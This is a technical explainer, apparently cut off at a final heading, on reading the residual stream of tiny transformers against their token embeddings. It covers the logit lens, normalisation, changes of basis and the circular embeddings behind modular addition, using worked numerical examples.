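# Reading the residual stream of tiny transformers against their token embeddings

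## Token vectors, the residual stream and why researchers make models tiny

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words, fragments of words, digits) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on transformers. The network turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. It changes that vector step by step, and the final version determines the prediction. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a network's internal vectors and weights to work out how it computes its output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with behavioural study, which compares only inputs and outputs.

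One of the simplest techniques in this field is to take a vector from the middle of the computation and check which token's vector it most resembles. If it points the same way as the vector for "3", the network may have computed a 3 by that stage. The technique is easiest to study in tiny transformers, which usually have one layer and keep only two to eight numbers per token. The number of entries in each vector is its dimension, written d. Researchers train these models on artificial tasks such as counting round a clock face.

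### From token to probability

The model begins with a learned table that holds one vector per token, called the token embedding. The same token can appear anywhere in a sequence, so simple designs add a second learned vector for its position, called the position embedding.

The next component, the attention head, is the only one that moves information between positions. Three learned matrices turn each position's vector into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives a score, which the model divides by the square root of the head's size. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to one. The head's output is the weighted sum of the value vectors. Later positions get weight zero because they contain the tokens the model has to predict.

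The model adds this output to the vector already there. Then the MLP, a small feed-forward network, processes each position's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer one, sets the negative entries to zero (in the common ReLU version) and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to d numbers. The model adds these to the position's vector as well. The final step uses the unembedding, which, like the embedding, is a table with one vector per token. The dot product of each token's unembedding vector with the final vector is that token's logit, or raw score, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

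Mahajne and Moldwin (2026), in *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, trained a model with d = 2 to repeat the latest even number after a plus sign, and they condense its whole computation into four lines. In slightly adapted notation:

```
eᵢ = xᵢ + pᵢ                        token embedding + position embedding
zᵢ = eᵢ + Attn(e)ᵢ                  first addition
hᵢ = zᵢ + MLP(zᵢ)                   second addition
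P(next token) = softmax(W_U hᵢ + b)  unembedding and probabilities
```

Here i is the position, W_U is the unembedding and b is a learned constant for each token.

### One token followed through two dimensions

The example uses arithmetic modulo p, which keeps only the remainder after division by p. A clock does this with p = 12. Five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock, because 15 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 3. Modulo 4, the only numbers are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and adding 1 to 3 gives 0.

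Suppose a model reads two tokens and must output the first token plus 1, modulo 4. The numbers here are invented for illustration. The vectors for 0, 1, 2 and 3 are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), the same four vectors serve as the unembedding, and b is zero. The input is "1, 0", so the right answer is 2. The model makes its prediction at the second position, where the token is 0.

With a position embedding of (0, 0.2), the first line gives e = (1, 0) + (0, 0.2) = (1, 0.2). The position embedding at the first position is (0.2, 0), so the token 1 enters the residual stream there as (0.2, 1).

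Let the attention scores be 2.2 for the first position and 0 for the second. Softmax turns them into weights of about 0.9 and 0.1. If the value matrix doubles a vector, the head's output is 0.9 × (0.4, 2) + 0.1 × (2, 0.4) = (0.56, 1.84), and the first addition gives z = (1.56, 2.04).

Suppose one hidden unit in the MLP is active for this input. It reads the second entry, 2.04, and adds −2 times that number to the first entry and −1 times it to the second. The MLP's output is therefore (−4.08, −2.04), and the final vector is h = (−2.52, 0). The logits of tokens 0, 1, 2 and 3 are −2.52, 0, 2.52 and 0. Softmax gives token 2 a probability of about 86 percent.

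Before the MLP, z has its largest dot product with the token vector for 1. After the MLP, h lies exactly in the direction of the token vector for 2. Attention may have copied the 1, and the MLP may then have added one to it, doubled it, or pushed it towards 2 as it would any input. A single input cannot distinguish these rules, but running all sixteen possible inputs would.

### A vector that is a sum

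In this computation, the head and the MLP add their outputs without overwriting anything. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) traces the name "residual stream" to the way each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it. This view goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, in which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) define the residual stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Barez and colleagues (2026) still give that sum as the standard account, for any number of layers.

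The practical gain is that a researcher can take the final vector apart. An unembedding is a set of dot products, and the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so every part's share of every logit follows by simple arithmetic. For the invented model:

| Term | Vector | Logit of 0 | Logit of 1 | Logit of 2 | Logit of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
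| Position embedding | (0, 0.2) | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Attention head | (0.56, 1.84) | 0.56 | 1.84 | −0.56 | −1.84 |
| MLP | (−4.08, −2.04) | −4.08 | −2.04 | 4.08 | 2.04 |
| Sum | (−2.52, 0) | −2.52 | 0 | 2.52 | 0 |

The MLP's own output favours 2, but it also favours 3 by half as much, because it partly cancels what the embedding and the head have added to the residual stream. Only the sum of all three points at 2 without also favouring another token. Comparing the MLP's output with the token vectors therefore tests something different from comparing the running total with them, and the two can give different results for the same model.

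Elhage and colleagues also infer from the additive structure that the attention heads in a layer act independently, each adding its own term to the sum. The residual stream also has no preferred axes. If it is rotated, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it is rotated to match, the model behaves exactly as before. A single entry such as the 2.04 above therefore means nothing by itself. Rotation preserves the lengths of vectors and the angles between them, which is a good reason to compare a residual vector with token vectors rather than read its coordinates individually.

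"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" plainly acknowledges that its framework does not account for MLPs, and the models it studies have none. Attention is linear when its weights are fixed, so a researcher can multiply its matrices together and trace a token's influence through to the logits. This doesn't work for the MLP, because it sets negative numbers to zero, which is not a linear step. In modular arithmetic tasks, the MLP is often the part researchers most want to understand.

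### One table of token vectors or two

The invented model had tied embeddings, meaning it used the same vectors to read tokens in and to score them at the end. An untied model learns separate input and output vectors, so "the vector for 2" could mean either one.

Tying became common practice after Press and Wolf proposed it in 2017, because it saved parameters and improved the recurrent networks of the day. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, note that the Qwen3 family now ties the input and output tables in its smaller models but not in its larger ones, while OLMo 2 and 3 untie them at every size. In an untied OLMo model with a billion parameters, they found that a token's input and output vectors were nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine of 0.012. The average rose to 0.574 after they fitted the best linear map from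 one table to the other. *Representational Capacity* (2026) likewise finds the two tables largely orthogonal in several untied models. Lopardo and colleagues' results also suggest that a tied vector, at least in models of that size, is mostly an output vector that also has to serve as input. When they compared a tied table with both tables of the untied model, it resembled the output table more (0.719 after a linear fit, against 0.525 for the input table).

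For a modular shift the difference is sharp, as a short proof shows. Take a model with no layers, in which the embedding goes straight to the unembedding. If the tables are tied, the score of token j after token k is the dot product of their vectors, and it is the same in both directions. Call it s(j, k). To add one modulo 4, the model must prefer 1 to 3 after a 0, 2 to 0 after a 1, 3 to 1 after a 2, and 0 to 2 after a 3. Put together, these demands read

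s(0, 3) > s(2, 3) > s(1, 2) > s(0, 1) > s(0, 3),

which makes a number larger than itself. So in a tied model the attention head or the MLP has to do the shifting. An untied model can do without them. Training could place the output vector of 2 exactly where the input vector of 1 lies, and likewise for the other tokens, and the model would add one without any computation in between. A residual vector sitting right on top of the output vector for 2 would then be nothing more than the untouched embedding of a 1. Elhage and colleagues give the general form of this warning: the unembedding need not be the inverse of the embedding, because this direct path helps to predict what comes next after a token.

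### Rescaling before reading

The four lines above leave out a step that most transformers contain. Before a part reads the residual stream, the model normalises the vector, which means that it brings it to a standard size. LayerNorm subtracts the mean μ of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation σ. RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper substitute, skips the subtraction:

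```
LayerNorm:  yⱼ = gⱼ (aⱼ − μ) / σ + cⱼ
RMSNorm:    yⱼ = gⱼ aⱼ / √((a₁² + … + a_d²) / d)
```

The gains g and shifts c are learned. When the entries already average zero, the two methods divide by the same number.

Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, show that LayerNorm, before gain and shift, removes the part of the vector that lies along (1, 1, …, 1) and rescales the rest to length √d. Losing one dimension matters little in a model with thousands. With d = 2, however, their formula implies that only one direction remains, and fixing the length leaves only its sign, so every vector ends up at (1, −1) or (−1, 1) unless its two entries are equal or nearly equal, which is rare. The final vector of the invented model, (−2.52, 0), would become (−1, 1), where tokens 1 and 2 have the same score.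 RMSNorm would turn it into about (−1.41, 0), which still points at token 2. LayerNorm is much less harmful at d = 4, since the vectors can still occupy a sphere in three dimensions.

Analyses of large models tend to leave normalisation out of the equations. Elhage and colleagues justify this by noting that one can merge the subtraction, gains and shifts into the neighbouring weights, leaving only a division by one number per vector. The same merging works when d = 2, but the division then removes nearly all the information in the vector, so anyone reading a two-dimensional model needs to know whether and how it normalises.

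### Why two to eight dimensions

Elhage and colleagues argued in 2021 for starting with the simplest possible models. Their models had no more than two layers, but they typically used 768 numbers per token (12 attention heads of 64 each) and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. For a single head, a table showing how attending to each token changes the score of every token would have about 2.5 billion entries with that vocabulary, compared with 25 for a vocabulary of five tokens.

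When d = 2, a flat plot shows the model's vectors exactly. Researchers usually have to flatten high-dimensional vectors to draw them, which loses information. Mahajne and Moldwin could draw all 96 combinations of their 12 tokens and 8 positions in one plane, along with the regions where each token scores highest. A single flat plot can't fully show vectors of four or eight numbers, but a researcher can still print every vector in full and read it.

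A tiny model often has few enough possible inputs to list them all. *From Zero to (Mechanistic) Interpretability* (2025), a course project with d = 4, uses sequences of eight digits from 0 to 3, and its code generates all 4⁸ = 65,536 of them. Researchers can therefore check a claim about such a model on every input, whereas they can check a claim about a language model only on a sample. Training is also fast. Mahajne and Moldwin report 10 to 15 minutes on a laptop without a graphics processor, so researchers can easily train the same model again from a different random start.

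Some working transformers are even smaller. *Infinity Machine* (2026), a paper about an AI agent that carries out research, describes a five-parameter transformer that the agent designed to add two ten-digit numbers. The transformer got all 10,010 test additions right.

A very small residual stream can be harder to interpret. In a wide stream, different parts of the model can write to separate directions without interfering with one another. Two dimensions don't leave enough room for this, so the token, position, fetched value and correction are all added into the same two numbers, as in the table above. With so little room, a residual vector may also land near some token's vector without this meaning anything for the computation. All work of this kind therefore faces the question of when a residual vector's position among the token vectors reveals the algorithm, and when quite different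 algorithms would have put it in the same place.

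## Comparing a residual vector with the token vectors

Researchers compare a residual vector with each token vector by distance, angle or dot product, and the closest token can depend on which measure they use. They can take the token vectors from the input table or the output table, and can transform the residual vector first. Below, h is the residual vector, eₖ is the embedding of token k, uₖ is its unembedding vector and bₖ is its learned constant. Every comparison takes h and a table, and gives one number per token.

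| Comparison | Formula | Picks the token with | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | ‖h − eₖ‖ | the smallest value | Length and direction both matter, on the same scale for h and the tokens |
| Cosine similarity | h·eₖ / (‖h‖ ‖eₖ‖) | the largest value | Only direction matters |
| Logit lens | N(h)·uₖ + bₖ | the largest value | h already has the form that the unembedding reads |
| Fitted linear map | N(Ah + c)·uₖ + bₖ | the largest value | The map only translates h and does none of the model's work |

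N is the model's final normalisation, if it has one. The researcher fits the matrix A and the vector c to data, and can also compute distance and cosine with the output table instead of the input table.

Distance, cosine and dot product are closely related, because

‖h − eₖ‖² = ‖h‖² + ‖eₖ‖² − 2 h·eₖ.

The term ‖h‖² is the same for every token. If the token vectors also share one length, only the dot product varies, and all three measures rank the tokens identically. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, proves the simplest case: between vectors of length one, one minus the cosine is exactly half the squared distance. The agreement breaks down when token vectors differ in length. In this invented example h is (2, 1), and each measure picks a different token:

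| Token vector | Distance | Cosine | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: (2, 0) | **1.00** | 0.89 | 4 |
| B: (0.4, 0.2) | 1.79 | **1.00** | 1 |
| C: (4, 4) | 3.61 | 0.95 | **12** |

B points in exactly the same direction as h but is short, so C has the largest dot product with h because of its length, even though its direction is slightly different. Printing the lengths of the token vectors before choosing a measure is therefore worthwhile.

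### The logit lens

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, using GPT-2, whose largest version has 48 layers and keeps a vector of 1,600 numbers for each token. GPT-2 has tied embeddings, meaning it uses the same token table for input and output, and nostalgebraist applied that table to the vectors between layers. Many of the results made sense. For instance, after "GPT-3, an", intermediate layers gave "enormous" and "massive".

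The guesses generally moved towards the final prediction from layer to layer, and they almost never resembled the input token. In an addendum to the post, nostalgebraist qualified the second finding, reporting that the input token's rank often stayed in the hundreds or thousands across layers, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000.

The model computes its logits from h plus everything that later layers add to it. The logit lens sets those additions to zero, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) show in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. The resulting prediction is well defined for any model but may not be informative. In the invented model that adds one modulo 4, the lens decodes the vector after attention as token 1 because the MLP has not yet acted.

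Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended the idea from vectors to weights. They multiplied the matrices of attention heads and MLPs by the embedding table, which turns a head's weights into a table of token pairs readable without running the model. Their derivation requires a purely linear output step, as in GPT-2.

### Fitting a map first

How well the logit lens works depends heavily on the model. Belrose and colleagues report that it fails to give plausible predictions for GPT-Neo and BLOOM. For BLOOM and a small OPT model, its top token was often the input token in more than half the layers, unlike what nostalgebraist saw in GPT-2. The lens was also biased. In most layers of a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, the divergence between its average token probabilities and the model's final ones was 4 to 5 bits, compared with 0.0068 bits between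 a small and a large Pythia model.

Belrose and colleagues' remedy, the tuned lens, gives each layer its own matrix A and offset c and applies the logit lens to Ah + c. The offset approximates what later layers add on average, and the matrix corrects for layers that store information in different directions. They train both to reproduce the model's final probabilities rather than the correct answers, so that training doesn't reward the map for learning more than the model has learned. Across the models they tested, the tuned lens had much less bias and made better predictions than the logit lens.

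On a modular task this safeguard gives little protection, because a well-trained model's final probabilities are the correct answers. The map can then do the arithmetic itself. With the token vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), the matrix

```
A = | 0  −1 |
    | 1   0 |
```

makes a quarter turn, which carries each token's vector to the next one and so adds one modulo 4. Fitted to the untouched embedding of a 1, a tuned lens would print 2 before the model had computed anything. Its success would show that h contains enough information to determine the answer, which is also true of the input. Restricting A to rotations doesn't help, since the quarter turn is a rotation.

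### Which table supplies the token vectors

In an untied model, the input and output tables can give different answers that are both correct. The model in an earlier example adds one without any computation, because each number's output vector is the same as the input vector of the number before it. If its input table is the four vectors above, the output vector of 2 is (0, 1). For h = (0.2, 0.9), the cosine is highest with the input vector of 1, and the top token under the logit lens is 2, with a logit of 0.9. The vector h resembles the one the model has when it has just read a 1, and the model would output 2 if it stopped there.

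In the untied OLMo model whose input and output tables were nearly orthogonal, the output table is not simply a rotated copy of the input table. Lopardo and colleagues searched for the rotation that best aligned the two, and it raised the average cosine similarity to only 0.440.

In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of table matters in language models that process images. In these models, patches of a picture enter the residual stream as vectors that belong to no token. Across 15 such models, a GPT-5 judge found a description that fitted the picture for 32 percent of the vectors when the candidates came from the input table, ranked by cosine similarity, and for 24 percent when they came from the logit lens. The figure rose to 68 percent when the researchers compared the vectors with residual vectors that the same language model had produced for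 words in real sentences.

These results come from large models and a subjective measure, but the approach is easy to copy in a tiny model. A researcher can run every possible input, group the residual vectors at one point in the model by the number they should represent, and compare h with those groups as well as with the two tables.

### Leaving out the final normalisation

If a model normalises its last residual vector, the logit lens must normalise intermediate vectors in the same way. For example, suppose h = (0.2, 0.9), the four token vectors serve as the unembedding, and there are no learned constants. Without normalisation, h gives token 1 a probability of 50 percent. RMSNorm rescales h to about (0.31, 1.38), which raises that probability to 63 percent.

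The gap depends on the length of h. Zhang and Sennrich proved that RMSNorm's output doesn't change when its input is multiplied by a positive number, so the vector (2, 9) also gives 63 percent. Without the normalisation, it gives 99.9 percent. Residual vectors often grow as parts of the model add to them, so a researcher who skips normalisation could mistake this growth for rising confidence.

In this example the ranking of the tokens stays the same, because RMSNorm without learned gains changes only the vector's length. Gains can change the ranking. If the final RMSNorm multiplies the first entry by 5 and the second by 1, the vector becomes about (1.53, 1.38) and token 0 ranks first. Learned constants bₖ can also change the ranking, because their relative effect is larger when the vector is short. At d = 2, LayerNorm keeps only the sign of the difference between the two entries, and here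 tokens 1 and 2 tie at 44 percent each.

Published methods differ in how they handle normalisation. nostalgebraist's plots used vectors after layer normalisation but before its learned gains and shifts, while Belrose and colleagues' formula includes the full LayerNorm. Dar and colleagues leave normalisation out, arguing that it changes the magnitude of an update but not its direction. This is exactly true of RMSNorm without gains, but LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which changes the vector's direction.

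### A stretch that changes the nearest token

A more basic difficulty is that changes of coordinates other than rotations can also leave the model's output unchanged, and these do alter angles. For example, a model with no normalisation might use (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) as both embedding and unembedding vectors. The residual vector is again (0.2, 0.9), which is closest to token 1.

Suppose we now multiply by six the first entry of everything the model writes to the residual stream, including the embeddings. To compensate, we divide by six the weights that every part of the model, including the unembedding, applies to that entry. The residual vector becomes (1.2, 0.9). The embedding of token 0 becomes (6, 0), and its unembedding vector becomes (1/6, 0).

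| Token | Cosine before | Cosine after | Distance before | Distance after | Logit before | Logit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | **0.80** | 1.20 | 4.88 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | **0.98** | 0.60 | **0.22** | **1.20** | **0.9** | **0.9** |
| 2 | −0.22 | −0.80 | 1.50 | 7.26 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 3 | −0.98 | −0.60 | 1.91 | 2.25 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

The nearest token by cosine is now 0 instead of 1, but the model's outputs have not changed. Token 1 is still the nearest by distance, but only because of the direction of the stretch. A twentyfold stretch along (0.9, 0.8) would put token 0 at a distance of 1.20 and token 1 at 1.67.

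The same trick works for any invertible matrix M. We replace h with Mh, every writing matrix W with MW, and every reading matrix W with WM⁻¹. Each reading matrix then gives the same output as before, because WM⁻¹Mh = Wh, so the inputs to the MLP's ReLU and the attention scores don't change. Each unembedding vector uₖ becomes M⁻ᵀuₖ, where M⁻ᵀ is the transpose of M's inverse, and its dot product with Mh equals the old logit.

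*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) proves a converse for final vectors. If two models give identical probabilities on all inputs, and their final vectors and unembeddings vary in enough directions, then an invertible matrix relates their final vectors. The inverse transpose of that matrix relates their unembeddings after a reference token's vector is subtracted from each model's unembeddings. The outputs alone therefore cannot determine which of these coordinate systems is right.

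Some results do stay the same under every such change. The logit lens gives the same output, apart from the normalisation discussed below. So does a linear map fitted from scratch, because the best A absorbs M⁻¹, provided that the fitting procedure doesn't penalise large entries. The weights in a sum of token embeddings that equals h also stay the same. Before the stretch, (0.2, 0.9) was 0.2 times the embedding of 0 plus 0.9 times that of 1, and afterwards (1.2, 0.9) is 0.2 times (6, 0) plus 0.9 times (0, 1). In two dimensions with four tokens, however, many sets of weights give the same vector.

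Dar and colleagues' token-pair tables are unchanged by a change of basis M only if they are computed exactly. The exact computation uses a matrix that undoes the embedding table, which makes the factors of M cancel. They used the embedding table's transpose instead, so their result is unchanged only when M is a rotation. They chose the transpose because they wanted to show only the top few of 50,000 tokens, and the exact inverse did badly under that truncation. With a vocabulary of five, a researcher can print the whole token-pair table and use the exact version, as long as the token vectors span the space, which requires at least as many tokens as dimensions.

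Tying the embeddings removes much of the freedom to change basis. The stretched model is no longer tied, since token 0 has the embedding vector (6, 0) and the unembedding vector (1/6, 0). If the token vectors span the space, a change of basis M keeps the embedding and unembedding tables equal only when MᵀM is the identity, so M must be a rotation or a reflection. Two tied models that differ only by such a change have the same cosines and distances between vectors.

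### What each kind of normalisation permits

RMSNorm also rules out the sixfold stretch, which changes the root mean square by a factor of 1.63 for (0.2, 0.9) but by 5.86 for (0.9, 0.2), so no fixed adjustment of the weights can undo both changes. A rotation or reflection preserves lengths, so applying it before RMSNorm gives the same result as applying it after. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for storing language models with fewer bits, relies on this property. RMSNorm also permits rescaling the whole stream by a single factor, which changes no cosine.

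The learned gains are an obstacle because they scale individual entries. *QuaRot* and *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) both therefore merge them into the neighbouring weights. Merging the final gains keeps the logits the same but changes the unembedding vectors, and hence their cosines with h. Anyone who reports these cosines should merge the gains first, or at least say whether they did.

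Fewer rotations are possible with LayerNorm, because subtracting the mean removes the component along (1, 1, …, 1). A rotation must therefore map that direction to itself or its opposite. At d = 2, only four rotations and reflections do this: leaving the vector unchanged, swapping its two entries, flipping both signs, and swapping the entries while flipping both signs.

*SliceGPT* (2024), a method for shrinking language models, avoids this problem by moving the subtraction into the matrices that write to the residual stream. The rewritten model uses RMSNorm and gives the same outputs, and its residual stream can be rotated in any way without changing them, provided the weights are rotated to match. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses the same rewriting to align separately trained models.

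| Final and internal normalisation | Harmless changes of basis | Comparisons that survive |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any invertible matrix | Logits |
| RMSNorm without learned gains | Rotations, reflections, one common rescaling | Logits, cosines, order of distances |
| LayerNorm without learned gains | As for RMSNorm, but (1, …, 1) must stay on its line | The same, after subtracting the mean from each vector |

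If every part of the model reads the residual stream through LayerNorm, the component along (1, …, 1) doesn't affect the output, so training can leave it at any size. It would still affect a raw cosine, which is why the last row subtracts it.

### Does training pick sensible coordinates?

The stretch proves that a cosine can mislead, but not that it does so in a trained model. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) examines this question in a simpler model, which predicts what users will like from the dot products of two learned tables. The paper compares two training penalties on large numbers. If the penalty applies to the product of the tables, one can stretch the axes of one table and shrink those of the other without changing the training loss. In an extreme case, one such rescaling made the cosine between every pair of different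 items zero. If the penalty applies to each table separately, as ordinary weight decay does, the solution is unique up to rotation, which doesn't change the cosines.

This supports reading cosines in transformers trained with weight decay. In the stretched example, the squared entries of the two token tables add up to 8 before the stretch and about 76 after it, so weight decay would strongly penalise it. nostalgebraist gave a similar explanation for why the logit lens works: each layer only adds to the vector, and weight decay favours many small changes over a few large ones, which tends to keep the same coordinates from layer to layer. But Steck and colleagues leave open whether weight decay selects the scaling that best reflects meaning, and they expect deep models to be harder to interpret because different layers may be under different penalties.

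Bouhsine accepts their mathematics but disputes the conclusion they draw from it. He blames the practice of training with dot products and then measuring angles, and recommends keeping the vectors at length one throughout training. Normalising them afterwards does not help, because the stretch has already altered the angles. Anyone training a tiny transformer can keep its token vectors at length one, but this is not an option for a model that somebody else has already trained.

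### Aligning separately trained models

Rotations preserve cosines within one model, but they make it meaningless to compare raw vectors from two training runs. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, a single-author preprint, estimates how large the rotation between runs is. The method runs both models on the same batch of inputs and collects their residual vectors at the same point as the rows of two matrices, X and Y, with the mean subtracted. It then looks for the rotation or reflection R that brings X as close as possible to Y:

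R = argmin ‖XR − Y‖, subject to RᵀR = I.

This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution. If the singular value decomposition of XᵀY is USVᵀ, then R = UVᵀ.

McCann's smaller models have two layers, d = 64 and about 104,000 parameters, and they track nested brackets of three kinds. The larger ones are nine Pythia language models with d = 512 that differ only in their random start. He trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each residual vector from a few learned directions, on one model and tested it on the vectors of another. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average vector.

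Scores for independently trained bracket models ranged from −1.53 to −0.58 without alignment and from 0.965 to 0.987 after one rotation. For the Pythia models, scores after rotation ranged from 0.85 to 0.99. The rotations were large. On a standard measure of distance from no rotation, the Pythia average was 31.99, compared with about 32.00 for a random rotation in 512 dimensions.

McCann trained four more bracket models with the original's input and output tables copied in and frozen. All five models shared the same token vectors, but their internal residual vectors still differed by rotations of 9.4 to 10.7, compared with about 11.3 for a random rotation. The direction for nesting depth, which the shared output table reads, carried over from model to model without correction, but a direction used mainly inside the model did not. So a model can hold an intermediate result in directions that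 have little to do with its token vectors, where neither table would reveal it.

The claim that these rotations are completely random is less certain than the reconstruction scores, because the data barely constrain R in directions where the residual vectors hardly vary. The solver's values there may also look random.

Even after rotation, the autoencoder's learned directions were active on only some of the same inputs, with average correlations of 0.25 to 0.44 in the Pythia models. When McCann used the importance of each component in one bracket model to predict its importance in another, the correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69, and he found no rotation that made the weights match. Two models can therefore have nearly the same residual vectors, up to a rotation, and still divide the work differently among their components. McCann tested only models with at most 70 million parameters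 and d of at least 64, so it is unknown how well the method works with two to eight dimensions, where vectors can also line up by chance.

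## What a modular shift looks like in the vectors

A model that carries out "add one modulo p" with a single matrix has to arrange its token vectors in a particular way, because the rule covers all p tokens together. This arrangement is easier to recognise than any single nearest token, which describes only one vector, and some signs of it remain after a change of basis.

### From a repeated matrix to circles

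E(k) is the embedding of the number k. Suppose a single matrix S maps each token's vector to the next one, so that S E(k) = E(k + 1), with E(p) meaning E(0). After p applications of S, every token vector returns to its original value, and so does every weighted sum of token vectors.

Now look for directions that S merely multiplies by some number λ. These are the eigenvectors of S, and the numbers are its eigenvalues. Since p applications change nothing, λᵖ must equal 1. Among the complex numbers this has exactly p solutions:

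```
λ_f = cos(2πf/p) + i sin(2πf/p),   f = 0, 1, …, p − 1
```

Multiplying by λ_f makes a turn through f/p of a full circle, and f is the frequency. At f = 0 nothing moves. If p is even, f = p/2 makes a half turn, which flips the sign at every step. The other frequencies pair up, f with p − f, and each pair describes a rotation in an ordinary plane. Every token vector is therefore a sum of these pieces:

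```
E(k) = m + Σ [ a_f cos(2πfk/p) + b_f sin(2πfk/p) ] + (−1)ᵏ g
```

Here m, a_f, b_f and g are fixed vectors of d numbers, the sum runs over whole-number frequencies f between 0 and p/2, and g appears only when p is even.

The formula alone is not evidence of a shift, because any list of p vectors can be written this way using the discrete Fourier transform. S limits how many of these components can fit in the available dimensions. Eigenvectors with different eigenvalues are linearly independent, so each circle needs two separate dimensions, and the constant and the alternating sign need one each.

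With d = 2 and p above 2, this leaves a single circle. The constant and the alternating sign together also fill two dimensions, but they give only two different vectors, which is too few for p tokens. The frequency also can't share a factor with p, because different tokens would then have the same vector, as 1 and 7 would with frequency 2 and p = 12. The tokens may lie on an ellipse, which a change of basis turns into a circle.

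Many parts of a transformer also add a learned constant c, and the rule becomes S E(k) + c = E(k + 1). Subtracting the average of this equation over all k removes c, so the vectors minus their mean obey the original rule. The circle can therefore be centred anywhere without using up a dimension, and it makes sense to subtract the mean before looking for the circle.

Training produced such circles long before transformers. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, Paccanaro and Hinton (2000) gave each number from 0 to 9 a two-dimensional vector and each operation from −4 to +4 a 2 × 2 matrix. They trained the system so that multiplying the matrix by the vector gave a result closer to the right answer's vector than to any other number's. After training on 70 of the 90 sums, it got all 90 right. When the numbers ran from 0 to 49, one solution trained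 on 350 of the 450 sums got 446 right.

The ten vectors formed a regular polygon, but not in counting order. The matrix for +1 turned them by −108.02 degrees, about three times the 36 degrees between neighbours, so the circle had frequency 3. The numbers next to 0 were 3 and 7, so looking for 1 beside 0 would have missed a nearly perfect modular shift. But the system was not a transformer, and its design forced every operation to be a matrix, so the experiment shows how training solves the problem under that restriction.

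A circle can also form when nothing performs a shift. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) studies word embeddings derived from how often month names occur near each other in 17 million tokens of Wikipedia text. If that frequency depends only on how many months apart two names are, each row of the co-occurrence table is the previous row moved one place along. Such a table is called circulant, and its eigenvectors are the waves in the formula above, as *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) also explains.

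The months lay on two circles with median steps of 31 and 66 degrees, close to the ideal 30 and 60. The average cosine between predicted and actual positions was 0.96, compared with 0.35 after shuffling the labels. Nobody had trained these embeddings on naming the next month. A circle makes a linear shift possible but doesn't show that the model performs one.

### The quarter turn

For p = 4, the four token vectors of the earlier examples, from (1, 0) for 0 round to (0, −1) for 3, form such a circle. As before, the quarter turn R adds one:

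```
R = | 0  −1 |        R − I = | −1  −1 |
    | 1   0 |                |  1  −1 |
```

An attention head's output is added to the old vector in the residual stream. To apply R overall, a head that reads and writes at the same position therefore has to apply R − I, where I is the identity matrix. For token 0, the head outputs (−1, 1), and adding the old vector (1, 0) gives (0, 1).

The head's output is misleading when decoded by itself, as the MLP's output was in the first worked example. The vector (−1, 1) has a dot product of 1 with both token 1 and token 2, so the head seems to add one or two. The error is larger with twelve tokens on a circle of frequency 1. The vector the head must add points 105 degrees ahead of the old vector, although adjacent tokens are only 30 degrees apart, so the head seems to add three or four.

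The effect shrinks if the head writes a longer vector. For example, the logits also favour the right token when the head supplies 5R − I, which turns (1, 0) into (−1, 5). Training tends to lengthen the vector because this raises the probability of the right answer. Paccanaro and Hinton's matrices also stretched the number vectors as well as rotating them.

If the head reads from a different position, the source token's vector is not in the residual stream at the position where the head writes. The head then adds R, or a multiple of it, to the vector of the token already there.

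### Where the shift can happen

The product of a head's value and output matrices can be R or R − I. The essay *Why does Claude Speak Byzantine Music Notation?* (2025) describes this as a plausible way for a single attention head to move letters along the alphabet by a fixed amount, but does not claim that any particular head does so.

The MLP can apply the same matrix despite its ReLU. Any number x equals ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), so a pair of hidden units can pass x through unchanged. In two dimensions, four hidden units are enough to apply R − I exactly. Finding the shift in the MLP therefore doesn't show that the shift needed a non-linear step.

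An untied unembedding can perform the shift without changing the residual vector, as in the earlier example where the output vector of 2 lay on the input vector of 1. The input vectors don't need to form a circle. If they are distinct and equally long, placing the output vector of k + 1 on E(k) gives the right answer, because each input vector has its largest dot product with itself. The derivation of the circle applies only when the shift happens inside the residual stream and the old and new vectors belong to the same table.

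These parts can also split the rotation. A head might turn the vector by 45 degrees and the unembedding might account for the other 45. The residual vector after the head would then lie halfway between two input vectors, so no choice of nearest token would describe it well.

### Why adding one is linear

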